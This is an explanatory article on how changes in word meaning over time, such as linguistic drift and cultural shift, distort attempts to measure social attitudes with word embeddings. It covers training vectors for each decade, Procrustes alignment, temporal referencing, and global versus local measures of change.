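# How changes in word meaning over time affect the measurement of social attitudes with word embeddings

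## Word vectors and the ways words change meaning

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word. A program learns the vector from the words that appear near that word in a large collection of text, so words used in similar ways get similar vectors. Social scientists use the distances between these vectors to study how the books and newspapers of a period portray groups such as women, immigrants or the poor, and they compare decades to see whether attitudes changed. The comparison works only to the extent that the words involved keep their meanings, and many words change meaning over time.

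*Gay* is the usual example of a word whose meaning has changed. *Cultural Shift or Linguistic Drift?* (Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky, 2016) compares American sentences containing the word from the 1850s and the 1990s. In the 1850s it describes weddings ("Gay bridals and other merry-makings of men"), and in the 1990s it occurs in a phrase about gay rights demonstrations. Suppose a researcher measured how close *gay* lies to cheerful words in each decade and treated the result as a measure of attitudes towards gay people. Attitudes would appear to worsen over the twentieth century, although the early texts were not about gay people. Nobody would make that mistake with *gay*, but most changes of meaning are much harder to notice.

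### How neighbouring words become numbers

Embeddings rest on an idea from the linguistics of the 1950s, the distributional hypothesis: words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Embeddings*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, illustrate it with the word *ongchoi*. A reader who has never met the word, but who sees it sautéed with garlic and served over rice, and who has seen spinach and chard in the same company, will guess that it is a leafy green. (It is water spinach.)

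A program can make a similar guess by counting. It goes through a text, looks at, say, the four words on either side of each occurrence of a word, and keeps a tally of what it finds there. Jurafsky and Martin give counts of this kind from Wikipedia, here for three words and three of their possible neighbours:

| | pie | data | computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **cherry** | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| **digital** | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
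| **information** | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

Each row is a vector. A real table has a column for every word in the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000 columns, and most of the cells are zero.

The usual measure of closeness between two rows is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. To compute it, multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both vectors:

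cos(v, w) = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + vₙwₙ) / (|v| |w|)

For *digital* and *information*, the numerator is 12,254,481 and the vector lengths are about 2,371 and 5,188, which gives a cosine of 0.996. For *cherry* and *information*, the numerator is only 40,716 and the cosine is 0.018. Without dividing by the lengths, common words would look similar to everything because they have large counts everywhere. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions (which cannot happen with raw counts, since no count is negative). Cosine distance is one minus the cosine.

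Raw counts make crude vectors, because words like *the* turn up beside everything. Positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words meet with how often they would meet by chance:

PPMI(w, c) = max( log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)) ], 0 )

If the small table above were the whole corpus, *cherry* and *pie* would occur together about 24 times as often as chance predicts, a score of 4.6 with logarithms to base 2. *Information* and *pie* would occur together about a sixtieth as often as chance predicts, which gives a negative logarithm that the formula replaces with zero. Rare words can get very high scores from a few chance co-occurrences. *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)*, an appendix to the same textbook, gives the common remedy of raising the counts of neighbouring words to the power 0.75 before turning them into probabilities. This lowers the scores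 of rare neighbouring words.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) compresses the PPMI table. It keeps the directions along which the rows differ most and discards the rest, so a few hundred numbers per word replace tens of thousands. Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, kept 300. Each number no longer corresponds to a particular neighbouring word, but the short vectors tend to be more robust. For instance, *car* and *automobile* have separate, unrelated columns in the full table, and compression can capture what they share.

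Skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS), the best-known method in the word2vec software, learns short vectors without building the table. It starts from random vectors and trains a classifier to predict whether one word is likely to appear near another. From the phrase "tablespoon of apricot jam", it takes *apricot* and *jam* as a true pair, and it makes false pairs by matching *apricot* with random words such as *Tolstoy* or *matrix*. Each step moves the vectors of the true pair closer together and those of the false pairs further apart. After training, the researcher discards the classifier and keeps the vectors.

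GloVe, short for Global Vectors, returns to counts by fitting vectors to the co-occurrence statistics of an entire corpus (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014). The method relies on ratios of probabilities. For example, *solid* is about nine times as likely to occur near *ice* as near *steam*, which helps to tell the two apart, whereas *water* is almost equally likely near both. The four methods are more closely related than they appear, since word2vec implicitly optimises a function of a PPMI-weighted count table, as Jurafsky and Martin point out.

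All of them give each spelling one vector. In a modern corpus, the vector for *cell* therefore blends its senses from prisons, biology and telephones, in proportions that depend on the corpus. A word's vector also depends on how many surrounding words the researcher counts. With two words on each side, the nearest neighbours of *Hogwarts*, the school in the Harry Potter novels, are other fictional schools; with five, they are *Dumbledore* and *Malfoy*, characters from the same books. So two words described as "close" may refer to the same kind of thing or merely belong to the same topic.

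### Linguistic drift and cultural shift

Linguists classified changes of meaning by their outcome long before anyone computed them. Traugott, in *Semantic change*, lists the main types, which textbooks still use. A word can narrow (Old English *deor* meant any animal before it meant a deer) or broaden. It can acquire a bad sense, as *knave* did after first meaning a boy, or a good one, as *nice* did after meaning "foolish". Many other changes come from metaphor or metonymy, as when *board*, a word for a table, came to mean the people who sit around one and govern. Kutuzov, Øvrelid and colleagues (2018), in *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts*, trace much of this scheme to the linguist Leonard Bloomfield, who in 1933 proposed nine classes, six of them in opposed pairs.

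A word's old and new senses coexist, sometimes for centuries. Tahmasebi, Borin and Jatowt (2018), in *Survey of Computational Approaches to Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, write the usual course as A > A+B > B, meaning that the word has one sense, then both, then only the new one. Because an embedding blends the senses, it mostly captures the middle stage, as a slow change in the mixture.

For measuring attitudes, the most important distinction between changes in meaning is their cause. Linguistic drift is slow change that follows regular patterns found across many words and languages. One such pattern is subjectification, in which words move towards meanings that express the speaker's own point of view. *Actually* once served mainly to state facts ("dinners which you have actually eaten") and now often signals an attitude ("I actually agree"). *Promise* first described a pledge to pay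 a debt and later came to express the speaker's expectation, as with a day that "promised to be lovely". Another pattern is grammaticalisation, in which words with content take on grammatical functions. Latin *casa*, a small house, became the French preposition *chez*, and English *be going to* went from describing motion to marking the future. Such changes run almost entirely in one direction and recur in unrelated languages.

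The standard example of a verb that changed meaning is *must*. Traugott and Dasher (2009), in *The development of modal verbs*, distinguish its deontic meaning, which concerns obligation ("we must have faith"), from its epistemic meaning, which concerns conclusions ("you must have heard"). On Traugott's account, the epistemic meaning grew out of the deontic one through inference. If somebody is obliged to do something, a listener can conclude that it will happen, and with enough repetition that conclusion becomes part of what the word means. The linguist Eve Sweetser had earlier proposed that the change came from a metaphor in which reasoning compels a conclusion much as social force compels an act. Both accounts explain the change without any event outside the language. English writers regularly used *must* for inferences from the fifteenth century on, so what Hamilton and colleagues treat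 as a shift between the 1850s and the 1990s is presumably a change in how often each use occurs, which is enough to move a vector.

Cultural shift is change in a word's use caused by something outside language, such as a technology, a war or a social movement. *Virus* moved from disease to computers, and *car* shifted from unmotorised vehicles to motorised ones once the automobile arrived. Researchers draw the boundary of the category in slightly different places. Kutuzov and colleagues reserve "linguistic drift" for changes in a word's core meaning and "cultural shift" for changes in its associations, such as the link between *Syria* and war after fighting began there. *Gay* is hard to classify by that rule because its core meaning changed for social reasons. Hamilton and colleagues sort by cause, which is cleaner but groups together two quite different kinds of change. *Gay* came to refer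 to something else, whereas *Syria* still referred to the same country after its reputation changed. Only the second kind of change gives researchers information about attitudes.

A single change in meaning can have more than one kind of cause. *Cell* gained its telephone sense because cell phones were invented and because speakers shortened *cell phone* to *cell*, an ordinary linguistic process called ellipsis.

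Whether cultural shifts or linguistic changes count as signal depends on the research question. A historian who wants to know when a technology or a movement entered ordinary life is looking for cultural shifts, and the gradual change in words like *must* and *actually* is noise. A historical linguist in search of general rules treats cultural shifts as noise, because no theory of language could predict the mobile phone. Kutuzov and colleagues observe that collections divided into short periods suit the study of social and cultural change, while linguistically motivated change needs longer periods.

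Social attitudes are especially hard to measure with word embeddings because an attitude can become part of a word's meaning. *Conceit* entered English around 1400 as a neutral word for an idea. Writers often used it beside negative words such as *wrong*, and in time, as Traugott describes, the disapproval became part of the definition. *Concept*, which entered English later and appeared in less negative contexts, stayed neutral. Words for people can change in the same way. In the eleventh century a *ceorl* was a man of low or no rank, but by the thirteenth the word had become *churl*, a base fellow. An embedding records which words appear together and doesn't separate what a word means from what people think of the thing it names, so the vector for *conceit* alone would never have shown that the disapproval had become part of the definition.

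### The two collections behind most studies

Much of this research uses two collections of historical text. One, Google Books N-grams, consists of counts of short word sequences from scanned books. Hamilton and colleagues put these books at about 6 per cent of all books ever published. The English part they used has about 850 billion words from 1800 to 1999, including about 75 billion from fiction. The French part has 190 billion words and the German part 43 billion over the same period, while the Chinese part has 60 billion, but only from 1950 on. The collection does not include full texts, so a researcher who finds an odd result cannot use it to read the original passages.

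The Corpus of Historical American English (COHA) is about two thousand times smaller than the English Google data, but its compiler chose the texts with more care. In *Expanding horizons in historical linguistics*, Davies introduced the version that the 2016 studies used. It has 400 million words from more than 100,000 texts dating from the 1810s to the 2000s. The texts come from fiction, popular magazines, newspapers and non-fiction books, in similar proportions from decade to decade. A 2021 update dropped the 1810s, which had little text, added the 2010s and film and television scripts, and brought the total to 475 million words.

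The corpus is only partly balanced across genres. According to *Composition of the Corpus of Historical American English*, fiction and scripts together make up between 49 and 58 per cent of every decade from the 1820s, but there are no newspapers before the 1860s. The 1820s contribute 7 million words and the 2010s 35 million, so the vectors for early decades are trained on much less text. The main fault of Google's larger collection is that the kinds of books in it change over time.

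### From text to a claim about society

A study of attitudes turns a collection of text into vectors, calculates a similarity score from the vectors, and uses the score to draw a conclusion about a society. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* (Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues, 2022) reviews a study by the political scientist Emma Rodman in which time affects each of these steps. Rodman trained word2vec on 3,105 *New York Times* articles with "equality" in the headline and measured how similar the vectors for *social* and *equality* were between 1855 and 2016. The similarity fell for a century and then rose.

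The curve appears to reflect changes in how writers used *social equality*, although on its own it suggests that Americans lost interest in social equality and later recovered it. In the nineteenth century, writers used the phrase as a euphemism when discussing racial segregation, and the similarity between the two words fell as that usage declined. The similarity rose again after 1955 because writers had begun to discuss economic relationships, in phrases such as *economic equality* and *social justice*. High scores at the start and end of the period therefore support entirely different claims, and this difference cannot be found from the scores alone.

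Time also affects the earlier steps. A newspaper of 1855 covered different subjects in a different style from later newspapers. Vectors trained separately on two periods also have unrelated axes, because training starts from random numbers. Researchers can still compare two words from the same period, but following one word across periods requires alignment, which means rotating one set of vectors onto the other.

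Studies of stereotypes usually compare lists of words rather than a single pair. They compute a bias score, which expresses how much closer a list of attribute words (traits, jobs or values) is to the words for one group than to the words for another. Any word on those lists can change meaning over time. According to Hamilton and colleagues, *nice* began to move from *refined* and *dainty* towards *pleasant* and *lovely* around 1890, so a list of pleasant words that includes *nice* measures something closer to refinement in a text from 1850.

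## Building vectors for each decade and making them comparable

Researchers usually follow a word through two centuries of text by training a separate set of vectors on each decade and then making the sets comparable. Hamilton and colleagues set out the best-known version of this procedure in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*. They built it to look for general laws of semantic change, and proposed that frequent words change more slowly and words with many senses change faster. Other researchers have since used it to study societies.

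### One model per decade

The first step is to sort the texts by decade. Hamilton and colleagues left out the 2000s in the Google data because Google had changed how it sampled books. They lowercased every word and removed punctuation. They then kept the 100,000 words in each Google collection, and the 50,000 in COHA, with the highest average frequency over the whole period.

A word also needed at least 500 occurrences in a decade in the Google data, or 100 in COHA, to get a vector for that decade. In the small 1820s part of COHA, 100 occurrences amount to about 14 per million words. Many words for small or rarely discussed groups fall below that threshold, so a study of attitudes towards those groups may have no early data.

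For each remaining word, the program counts the four words on either side as its context. SVD and SGNS then produce 300 numbers per word, while PPMI keeps its long rows of weighted counts. SGNS works through running text, which is slow, so for the Google data the researchers cut the largest samples to a billion words. They also deleted occurrences of common words at random, with probability

1 − √(10⁻⁵ / f)

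where f is the word's share of the text. A word that makes up 1 per cent of the text loses about 97 per cent of its occurrences, and a word with a share of one in 100,000 or less loses none.

### Why separately trained vectors do not match

Training determines how the words lie relative to one another but leaves the direction of the axes open. A rotation is multiplication by an orthogonal matrix Q, which means a matrix with QᵀQ = I, where I is the identity matrix. If Q rotates two vectors v and w together, their dot product stays the same:

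(Qv) · (Qw) = vᵀQᵀQw = v · w

Cosine similarity and the fit of an SGNS model to its text both depend only on dot products. Rotating all the vectors together therefore doesn't change how well they describe the text, and the rotation a training run produces depends partly on chance. Kutuzov and colleagues point out that two runs on the same text give entirely different numbers, although the similarities between words are roughly the same. A cosine between separately trained 1850 and 1950 vectors for *table* would therefore be meaningless.

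PPMI rows do not have this problem because each column corresponds to a particular context word. A researcher can compare two decades by keeping the columns they share. However, the vectors are poorer, as the tests at the end of this section show.

### Finding the best rotation

If no word had changed its meaning, the right rotation would lay one decade's vectors almost exactly on the next decade's. Alignment looks for the rotation that comes closest to doing so. Let W(t) be a matrix with one column for each word in decade t. Hamilton and colleagues choose the orthogonal matrix Q that minimises

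‖Q W(t) − W(t+1)‖

where the bars stand for the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. Mathematicians know this as the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and Schönemann published a general solution in 1966.

To derive it, write A for W(t) and B for W(t+1), and expand the square:

‖QA − B‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2 tr(QABᵀ)

Here tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first two terms are fixed because a rotation leaves lengths alone, so the task is to make the trace as large as possible. Singular value decomposition splits BAᵀ into UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ has non-negative numbers σ₁, σ₂, … on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Substituting this gives

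tr(QABᵀ) = tr(QVΣUᵀ) = tr(UᵀQVΣ) = z₁₁σ₁ + z₂₂σ₂ + …

where the z's are the diagonal entries of Z = UᵀQV. Z is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too, and no entry of an orthogonal matrix can exceed 1. The sum is therefore largest when every diagonal entry equals 1, which makes Z the identity matrix. Solving UᵀQV = I gives the answer:

Q = UVᵀ

With 300 dimensions, BAᵀ has only 300 rows and 300 columns however many words there are, so the calculation is quick. (The solution may include a reflection, which also preserves the similarities.)

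As an invented two-dimensional example of the method, suppose that *seed* and *signal* kept their meanings while *broadcast* moved all the way from *seed* to *signal*. Suppose also that the later training run happened to rotate every vector by 90 degrees.

| | Earlier vector | Later vector | Distance, no alignment | Distance, aligned on *seed* and *signal* | Distance, aligned on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
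| **seed** | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.11 |
| **signal** | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.11 |
| **broadcast** | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.55 |

Without alignment, all three words appear to have changed. If A and B contain only *seed* and *signal*, BAᵀ has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). This matrix is already a 90-degree rotation, so Q = BAᵀ. Q rotates the earlier *broadcast* vector from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which is at a right angle to the later vector, (−1, 0). The cosine distance is therefore 1 for *broadcast* and 0 for the other two words, which is correct because only *broadcast* changed.

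Before this calculation, researchers can subtract the average vector from each set, a step known as mean-centring. *A Wind of Change* (Schlechtweg, Hätty and colleagues, 2019) tested this step on 22 German words. Five annotators had compared uses of these words from 1750–1799 and 1850–1899 and rated how closely related the meanings were. Averaged over many settings, the rank correlation between measured change and the human ratings was 0.62 with mean-centring and 0.56 without. The step made almost no difference on legal texts in *AETAS* (2025), where the rankings of words by change with and without it correlated at 0.96 or higher.

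Researchers also have to choose the order in which to align the periods. Many align each period with its neighbour, which is easier because few words have had time to change. *Characterizing Linguistic Shifts in Croatian News via Diachronic Word Embeddings* (2025), for instance, starts from the newest period and works backwards. With this approach, a poor alignment between two periods also affects every period aligned after them.

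### What happens when many words move

The last column of the table shows the result of also aligning on *broadcast*. The best-fitting rotation is then about 117 degrees instead of 90, which makes the two stable words appear to have moved and hides almost half of the real change in *broadcast*. With 100 stable words instead of two, the error would be about half a degree and the distance for *broadcast* would be 0.99. The method therefore relies on most words keeping their meaning. It is least reliable when many words move in the same direction, because the rotation can then cancel part of that movement.

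*Unsupervised detection of diachronic word sense evolution* (2018) describes this assumption as of "uncertain validity", along with the assumption that the two sets of vectors differ only by a linear transformation. Real data show distortions like those in the invented example. In *Fake it Till You Make it*, Gruppi, Adalı and Chen (2021) aligned English texts from 1810–1860 with texts from 1946–2010, using all the shared words. After alignment, *bag*, which human annotators had judged stable, was slightly farther from its earlier vector (a distance of 0.41) than *bit*, which had gained its computing sense (0.40).

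Their remedy is to align only on words that seem stable. The program creates artificial examples of change by pushing some vectors towards those of other words, and trains a classifier to recognise them. It then aligns on the words the classifier labels stable, and repeats the process. After this alignment, the distance was 0.61 for *bit* and 0.01 for *bag*. These two words were hand-picked as illustrations, but an error of 0.4 in a stable word is as large as many real changes.

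A large group of items can also have too much influence on the rotation. *Mapping the changing structure of science through diachronic periodical embeddings* (2025) applies the same alignment to scientific journals and warns that medicine, which has many journals, may dominate the fit and so appear to change less than other fields. The same could happen in a collection of books if one subject supplies much of the vocabulary.

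Researchers still commonly choose a short list of stable words in advance. *Dynamics of Meaning* (2026) uses 210 such words to align Sinhala vectors from several centuries to those from the thirteenth. But this requires knowing which words are stable before measuring change. *AETAS* instead selects the 1,000 words that moved least in a first alignment and aligns again on those. The ranking of words by change stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.83, but errors in the first alignment affect which words look stable, so *AETAS* uses the second alignment only as a check on its main results.

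Even a perfect list would leave some error, because no rotation can fully reconcile independently trained spaces, as *A Computational Approach to Measuring Semantic Change in Sanskrit Literature* (2026) notes. Training many times on resampled text, then aligning and averaging the results, can reduce the randomness. *Word Embeddings* (2020) found that this significantly improved the detection of changes that human experts had identified.

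### Methods that avoid the rotation

The oldest alternative starts training for each period from the vectors of the one before. In *Temporal Analysis of Language through Neural Language Models* (2014), Kim, Chiu and colleagues used 10 million five-word sequences of English fiction for every year from 1850 to 2009. They trained on the 1850 text until the vectors stabilized, then continued training on the 1851 text, and so on, treating the first fifty years as a warm-up. If a word keeps appearing in similar contexts, its vector should change little. The cosine similarity between a word's 1900 and 2009 vectors was 0.93 for *by*, 0.41 for *gay* and 0.44 for *cell*. The vector for *cell* changed mainly after 1985, when mobile phones were spreading.

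The method's weakness is that a vector's movement also depends on how often the word occurs. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a word that drops out of use keeps its last vector and looks unchanged. A word that becomes common is updated many more times and can drift further for that reason alone. Schlechtweg and colleagues suspect that this is why the method did so badly on their German words, where its average correlation with the human ratings was −0.02. Jain (2020), in *GloVeInit at SemEval-2020 Task 1*, had more success with GloVe vectors, placing 13th and 10th among 33 teams in the two parts of a competition on detecting semantic change.

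Hamilton and colleagues combined the two approaches for SGNS, starting each decade from the previous decade's vectors and also rotating the results. Their "separate" SGNS models are therefore not fully independent. The researchers note that the vectors of frequent words may move more just because they receive more updates.

Joint training fits all the periods at once. Rudolph and Blei (2017), in *Dynamic Bernoulli Embeddings for Language Evolution*, give each word a new vector ρ(t) in every period but let all periods share one set of vectors for the context words, which keeps the axes in place. The training objective also contains a penalty for movement:

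(λ/2) Σ ‖ρ(t) − ρ(t−1)‖²

The sum runs over all words and all pairs of neighbouring periods. The larger λ is, the less a word's vector can move between periods. *Dynamic Word Embeddings for Evolving Semantic Discovery* (2017) uses a similar penalty on compressed PPMI tables. If the penalty's weight is zero, the periods are fitted independently, and as the weight grows without limit, each word ends up with a single vector for all periods.

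Joint training helps most when there is little text. One of the collections Rudolph and Blei used, of computer science abstracts, has only 471 words for 1953, far too few to train vectors for that year alone. They scored each method on how well it predicted words in held-out text (higher is better), and joint training brought consistent but small gains. On US Senate speeches, with two-word contexts, joint training scored −2.26, separate models −2.30 and a single model for all years −2.37. On the abstracts, with eight-word contexts, the scores were −2.228, −2.242 and −2.231, so separate models did slightly worse than the single model, which ignores time.

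In *Dynamic Word Embeddings*, Bamler and Mandt (2017) measured how far each word in Google Books had moved from its 1998 position in each of the next ten years. With vectors trained separately for each year and then aligned by rotation, the distances jumped in the first year and then hardly grew, which suggests that most of the movement was random. With their own joint model, the distances grew steadily. That is a good sign, but the steady growth is partly a result of the model's assumption that words move gradually.

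The same assumption can make social change harder to date. Penalizing movement between periods tends to spread a sudden shift over several of them. Models that use the whole series at once can also carry later associations back into earlier periods. Bamler and Mandt observed this on Twitter with the link between *presidential* and "clinton-trump". Their second version avoids this by using only past text for each period, but it predicts held-out text less well.

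Temporal referencing is much simpler. Dubossarsky, Hengchen and colleagues (*Time-Out*, 2019) pool the texts of all decades and attach a date to the words they want to study, so that *computer* becomes *computer₁₉₂₀* in texts from the 1920s. The word stays undated wherever it serves as context for another word. One training run then places every dated version in a single space, where researchers can compare them directly.

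To measure how much noise temporal referencing removes, Dubossarsky and colleagues trained on the decades of COHA from the 1920s to the 1970s and on a control corpus with the same texts shuffled across decades. Any change in the shuffled corpus must be noise. The average distance in the real corpus exceeded that in the shuffled one by 0.033 for aligned SGNS vectors and by 0.059 with temporal referencing. For PPMI, which needs no rotation, the difference rose only from 0.028 to 0.033. Most of the gain for SGNS therefore seems to come from avoiding alignment, and a little from having more text for the context words.

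In a second experiment, the researchers divided modern American text at random into seven artificial periods and simulated changes in meaning. They gradually gave 356 words the contexts of a second word, so that *shoulders*, for example, took on those of *horde*. Another 356 words became more frequent at the same rate but kept their own contexts. A word counted as changed if its largest movement fell in one of the middle four of the six steps between periods. Aligned SGNS classified only 37 per cent of the unchanged words correctly, barely better than the third expected if the largest movement fell at random, while temporal referencing reached 57 per cent. Both methods detected most of the words whose contexts had changed.

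Alignment did better in the German test. Schlechtweg and colleagues included a method similar to temporal referencing, which mixes text from two periods and replaces the target words with placeholders in one of them. Its average correlation with the human ratings was 0.47, against 0.62 for alignment, and the best single result, 0.87, came from aligned SGNS vectors. But the German test measures how well a method ranks words by degree of change, while the English one penalises false alarms. False alarms do more harm in a study of attitudes because they look like social trends, which is a reason to prefer temporal referencing there.

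Temporal referencing still depends on the context words keeping their meanings. If *nice* has the same context vector for 1850 and 1950, a group that writers called *nice* in both years will seem to have kept the same reputation, even though the word's meaning changed.

### How well the original vectors performed

Hamilton and colleagues tested their vectors on changes that were already known. From dictionaries and earlier research they collected 28 pairs of words that should have moved together or apart, such as *gay* with *lesbian* and *gay* with *happy*. They computed the similarity of each pair in every decade and checked whether it rose or fell over time as expected. The latest version of the paper corrects several faults in the first, including a wrong starting date for *gay* and overly strict frequency limits, and its scores are lower:

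| Method | Corpus | Correct direction | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SGNS** | Google Books | 100% | 88.9% |
| **SGNS** | COHA | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| **SVD** | Google Books | 92.6% | 81.5% |
| **SVD** | COHA | 95.8% | 62.5% |
| **PPMI** | Google Books | 77.1% | 51.9% |
| **PPMI** | COHA | 85.7% | 52.4% |

These percentages are less precise than they look. Some pairs were dropped for lack of text, and the SGNS and SVD scores are consistent with 27 usable pairs in Google Books and 24 in COHA. The two methods therefore differ by only two pairs in each corpus, with each method ahead in one. The pairs also come from only ten changing words, so one badly placed vector can cause several errors, and guessing would get half the directions right. More importantly, the test compares two words within the same decade, which requires no alignment. It supports using pairwise similarities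 over time but does not test the rotation.

A second test does depend on the rotation. For each method, the researchers listed the ten words that had moved furthest in Google's English fiction between the 1900s and the 1990s, and judged each one using the *Oxford English Dictionary* and other literature. They considered seven of the shifts on the SGNS list genuine, four on the SVD list and one on the PPMI list. The SGNS list includes *wanting*, which went from "lacking" to "desiring", and *headed*, which once mostly described heads and now describes a direction of travel. It also includes *romance*, because some scanned books had advertisements on their covers.

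Each method was scored on ten words, so a single different verdict changes a score by ten percentage points, and the judges were the people who had built the method. The test also covers only the words that moved most, so it cannot show how many real changes the method missed or how reliable it is for the smaller movements that stereotype studies often depend on.

The researchers classed *male*, from the SVD list, as borderline because the word still means the same thing, while its use in discussions of gender equality is relatively new. For a historian of attitudes, that new use could be the main finding.

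## The global and the local measure of change

The distance between two aligned vectors measures how much a word has changed but not whether the change is linguistic or cultural, which is why a word like *male* is hard to judge. In *Cultural Shift or Linguistic Drift?*, their other 2016 paper, Hamilton and colleagues compared two measures of change. They concluded that one responds more to linguistic drift and the other more to cultural shift, so researchers can use both to assess how far a change is linguistic or cultural. If this worked for individual words, researchers could set the linguistic changes aside and study the rest, which would remove much of the difficulty of measuring attitudes.

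### The two formulas

The global measure is the distance that most earlier studies had used. If w(t) is a word's aligned vector in decade t, its global change by the next decade is

d_G = 1 − cos( w(t), w(t+1) )

The local measure considers only the word's nearest neighbours. The program finds the 25 words closest to it in each of the two decades and merges the lists, which gives between 25 and 50 words n₁, n₂, and so on. It then records the word's similarity to each of them, once per decade:

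s(t) = ( cos(w(t), n₁(t)), cos(w(t), n₂(t)), … )

Local change is the cosine distance between the two lists of similarities:

d_L = 1 − cos( s(t), s(t+1) )

The number 25 is not critical, since Hamilton and colleagues found consistent results with anything from 10 to 50 neighbours.

Take *cell*, with four neighbours and invented similarities:

| | prison | dungeon | phone | mobile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
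| **Earlier decade** | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Later decade** | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Multiplying the rows entry by entry and adding the products gives 0.53. The rows have lengths of about 1.07 and 1.12, so their cosine is 0.44 and the local distance is 0.56, a large change.

Suppose a word moves together with its neighbours. In two dimensions, the word points at 0 degrees and two neighbours at 20 and −30 degrees, and all three turn by 60 degrees while the rest of the vocabulary stays where it was. The global distance is 1 − cos 60°, or 0.5. But the word's similarities to the two neighbours are 0.94 and 0.87 in both decades, so the local distance is zero, provided no other words have become closer.

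Related words tend to change meaning together. Yang Xu and Charles Kemp proposed in 2015 that synonyms and antonyms change in parallel and so stay closer to each other than randomly chosen words do. *Survey of Computational Approaches to Lexical Semantic Change* (2018) lists this as the "law of parallel change".

The local measure needs no alignment because each entry in s(t) compares two vectors from the same decade. Rotation preserves similarities within a decade, so neither the random axes of a training run nor a badly fitted alignment can affect the measure. *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* (2024) points out that researchers can compare nearest neighbours even across spaces with different numbers of dimensions. However, the formula requires a vector for every neighbour in both decades. There were no telephones in the 1850s, so a real comparison of *cell*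 between the 1850s and the 1990s would have to leave out *phone*, the neighbour that best reveals the new sense.

### Changes the local measure hides

Cosine distance does not depend on the length of the vectors, so the local distance is zero when all of a word's similarities shrink by the same factor. For example, if its similarities to four neighbours fall from (0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.35, 0.3, 0.25), the local distance is zero, although each similarity has halved. This could happen to a word that spreads into many unrelated contexts without being used mainly in any one of them.

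Angel, Gelbukh and colleagues (2020), in *NLP-CIC @ DIACR-Ita*, replaced the cosine with the average absolute difference between the two lists. This gives 0.325 instead of zero for the uniformly weakened word, and 0.575 for *cell*. Their competition system, which required both formulas to indicate change, correctly classified 15 of 18 Italian words. When they later varied the number of neighbours, the average difference worked well over a wider range than the cosine did. Eighteen words are too few to settle which formula is better, but the revised one detects a kind of change that the original cannot. Another way to detect weakening is to report a word's average similarity to its nearest neighbours separately, as *Metaphors' journeys across time and genre* (2026) does with 500 neighbours.

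Local distances also tend to be small. Similarities to near neighbours are all positive, so any two vectors of these similarities point in roughly the same direction. If a word exchanges all 25 of its neighbours, with similarities to the old ones falling from 0.6 to 0.4 and similarities to the new ones rising from 0.4 to 0.6, the local distance is only 0.08. A word with a global distance of 0.3 and a local distance of 0.1 has therefore not necessarily changed more globally than locally. Researchers have to put both measures on a common scale before comparing them.

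A word's neighbours can also change meaning, which introduces error into the local measure. *Cheerful* lost *gay* as a close neighbour during the twentieth century without changing its own meaning. If the similarity to *gay* fell from 0.7 to 0.1 while 24 other neighbours stayed at 0.7, the local distance for *cheerful* would be about 0.015, which is negligible. The error grows when several neighbours change at once. *Words are Malleable* (2017), a study of British parliamentary speeches, reduces this error by giving more weight to stable neighbours. Since each word's stability depends on that of its neighbours, the program has to recalculate all the stability scores repeatedly.

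### Nouns and verbs in six datasets

Hamilton and colleagues used parts of speech as a proxy because no large list of words labelled "cultural" or "linguistic" existed. Earlier researchers had argued that nouns change mostly for cultural reasons, such as new technologies, and that verbs are more susceptible to regular linguistic change. A measure that gives nouns relatively high scores should therefore be sensitive to cultural shift, and one that gives verbs relatively high scores should be sensitive to linguistic drift.

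They used the SGNS vectors from their earlier work. Four datasets came from Google Books and covered 1800 to the 1990s. Two came from COHA and covered 1850 to the 2000s. One COHA dataset treated each spelling as a separate word, and the other merged the forms of a word, such as *promise* and *promised*, into its dictionary form, or lemma.

| Dataset | Nouns | Verbs |
|---|---|---|
| **Google Books, all English** | 5,299 | 2,722 |
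| **Google Books, English fiction** | 4,941 | 3,128 |
| **Google Books, German** | 5,443 | 1,844 |
| **Google Books, French** | 2,310 | 4,992 |
| **COHA, words** | 4,077 | 1,267 |
| **COHA, lemmas** | 3,389 | 783 |

All these words are among the 10,000 most frequent in their dataset. The researchers excluded proper nouns and, in COHA, words that occur fewer than 500 times.

For every word, they computed both measures between each decade and the next, and rescaled each measure to a mean of zero and a variance of one. They then ran two regressions per dataset, one for each measure. In outline, the model for word i in decade t is

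change(i, t) = a · noun(i) + b · frequency(i, t) + decade(t) + u(i) + error

The coefficient a gives the difference between nouns and verbs in standard deviations. The model includes a frequency term because a word's frequency strongly affects both measures, and the decade term controls for anything that makes all words appear to change faster in some decades. The random effect u(i) allows for words that change quickly or slowly across all decades. Without it, the model would treat up to 19 measurements of the same word as independent.

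In all six datasets, nouns scored higher relative to verbs on the local measure than on the global one. The global measure usually showed more change in verbs, and the local measure showed more in nouns. The pattern remained statistically significant when the researchers grouped adjectives and adverbs with the verbs.

The size of the difference varied by language, and French nouns had high rates of change overall. The consistent finding is therefore the relative one, that switching from the global to the local measure raises the scores of nouns. The French data also contain more than twice as many verbs as nouns, whereas nouns outnumber verbs in every other dataset, by more than four to one among the COHA lemmas. The many inflected forms of French verbs probably do not account for the whole reversal, and errors in the part-of-speech labels could have contributed to the unusual French result.

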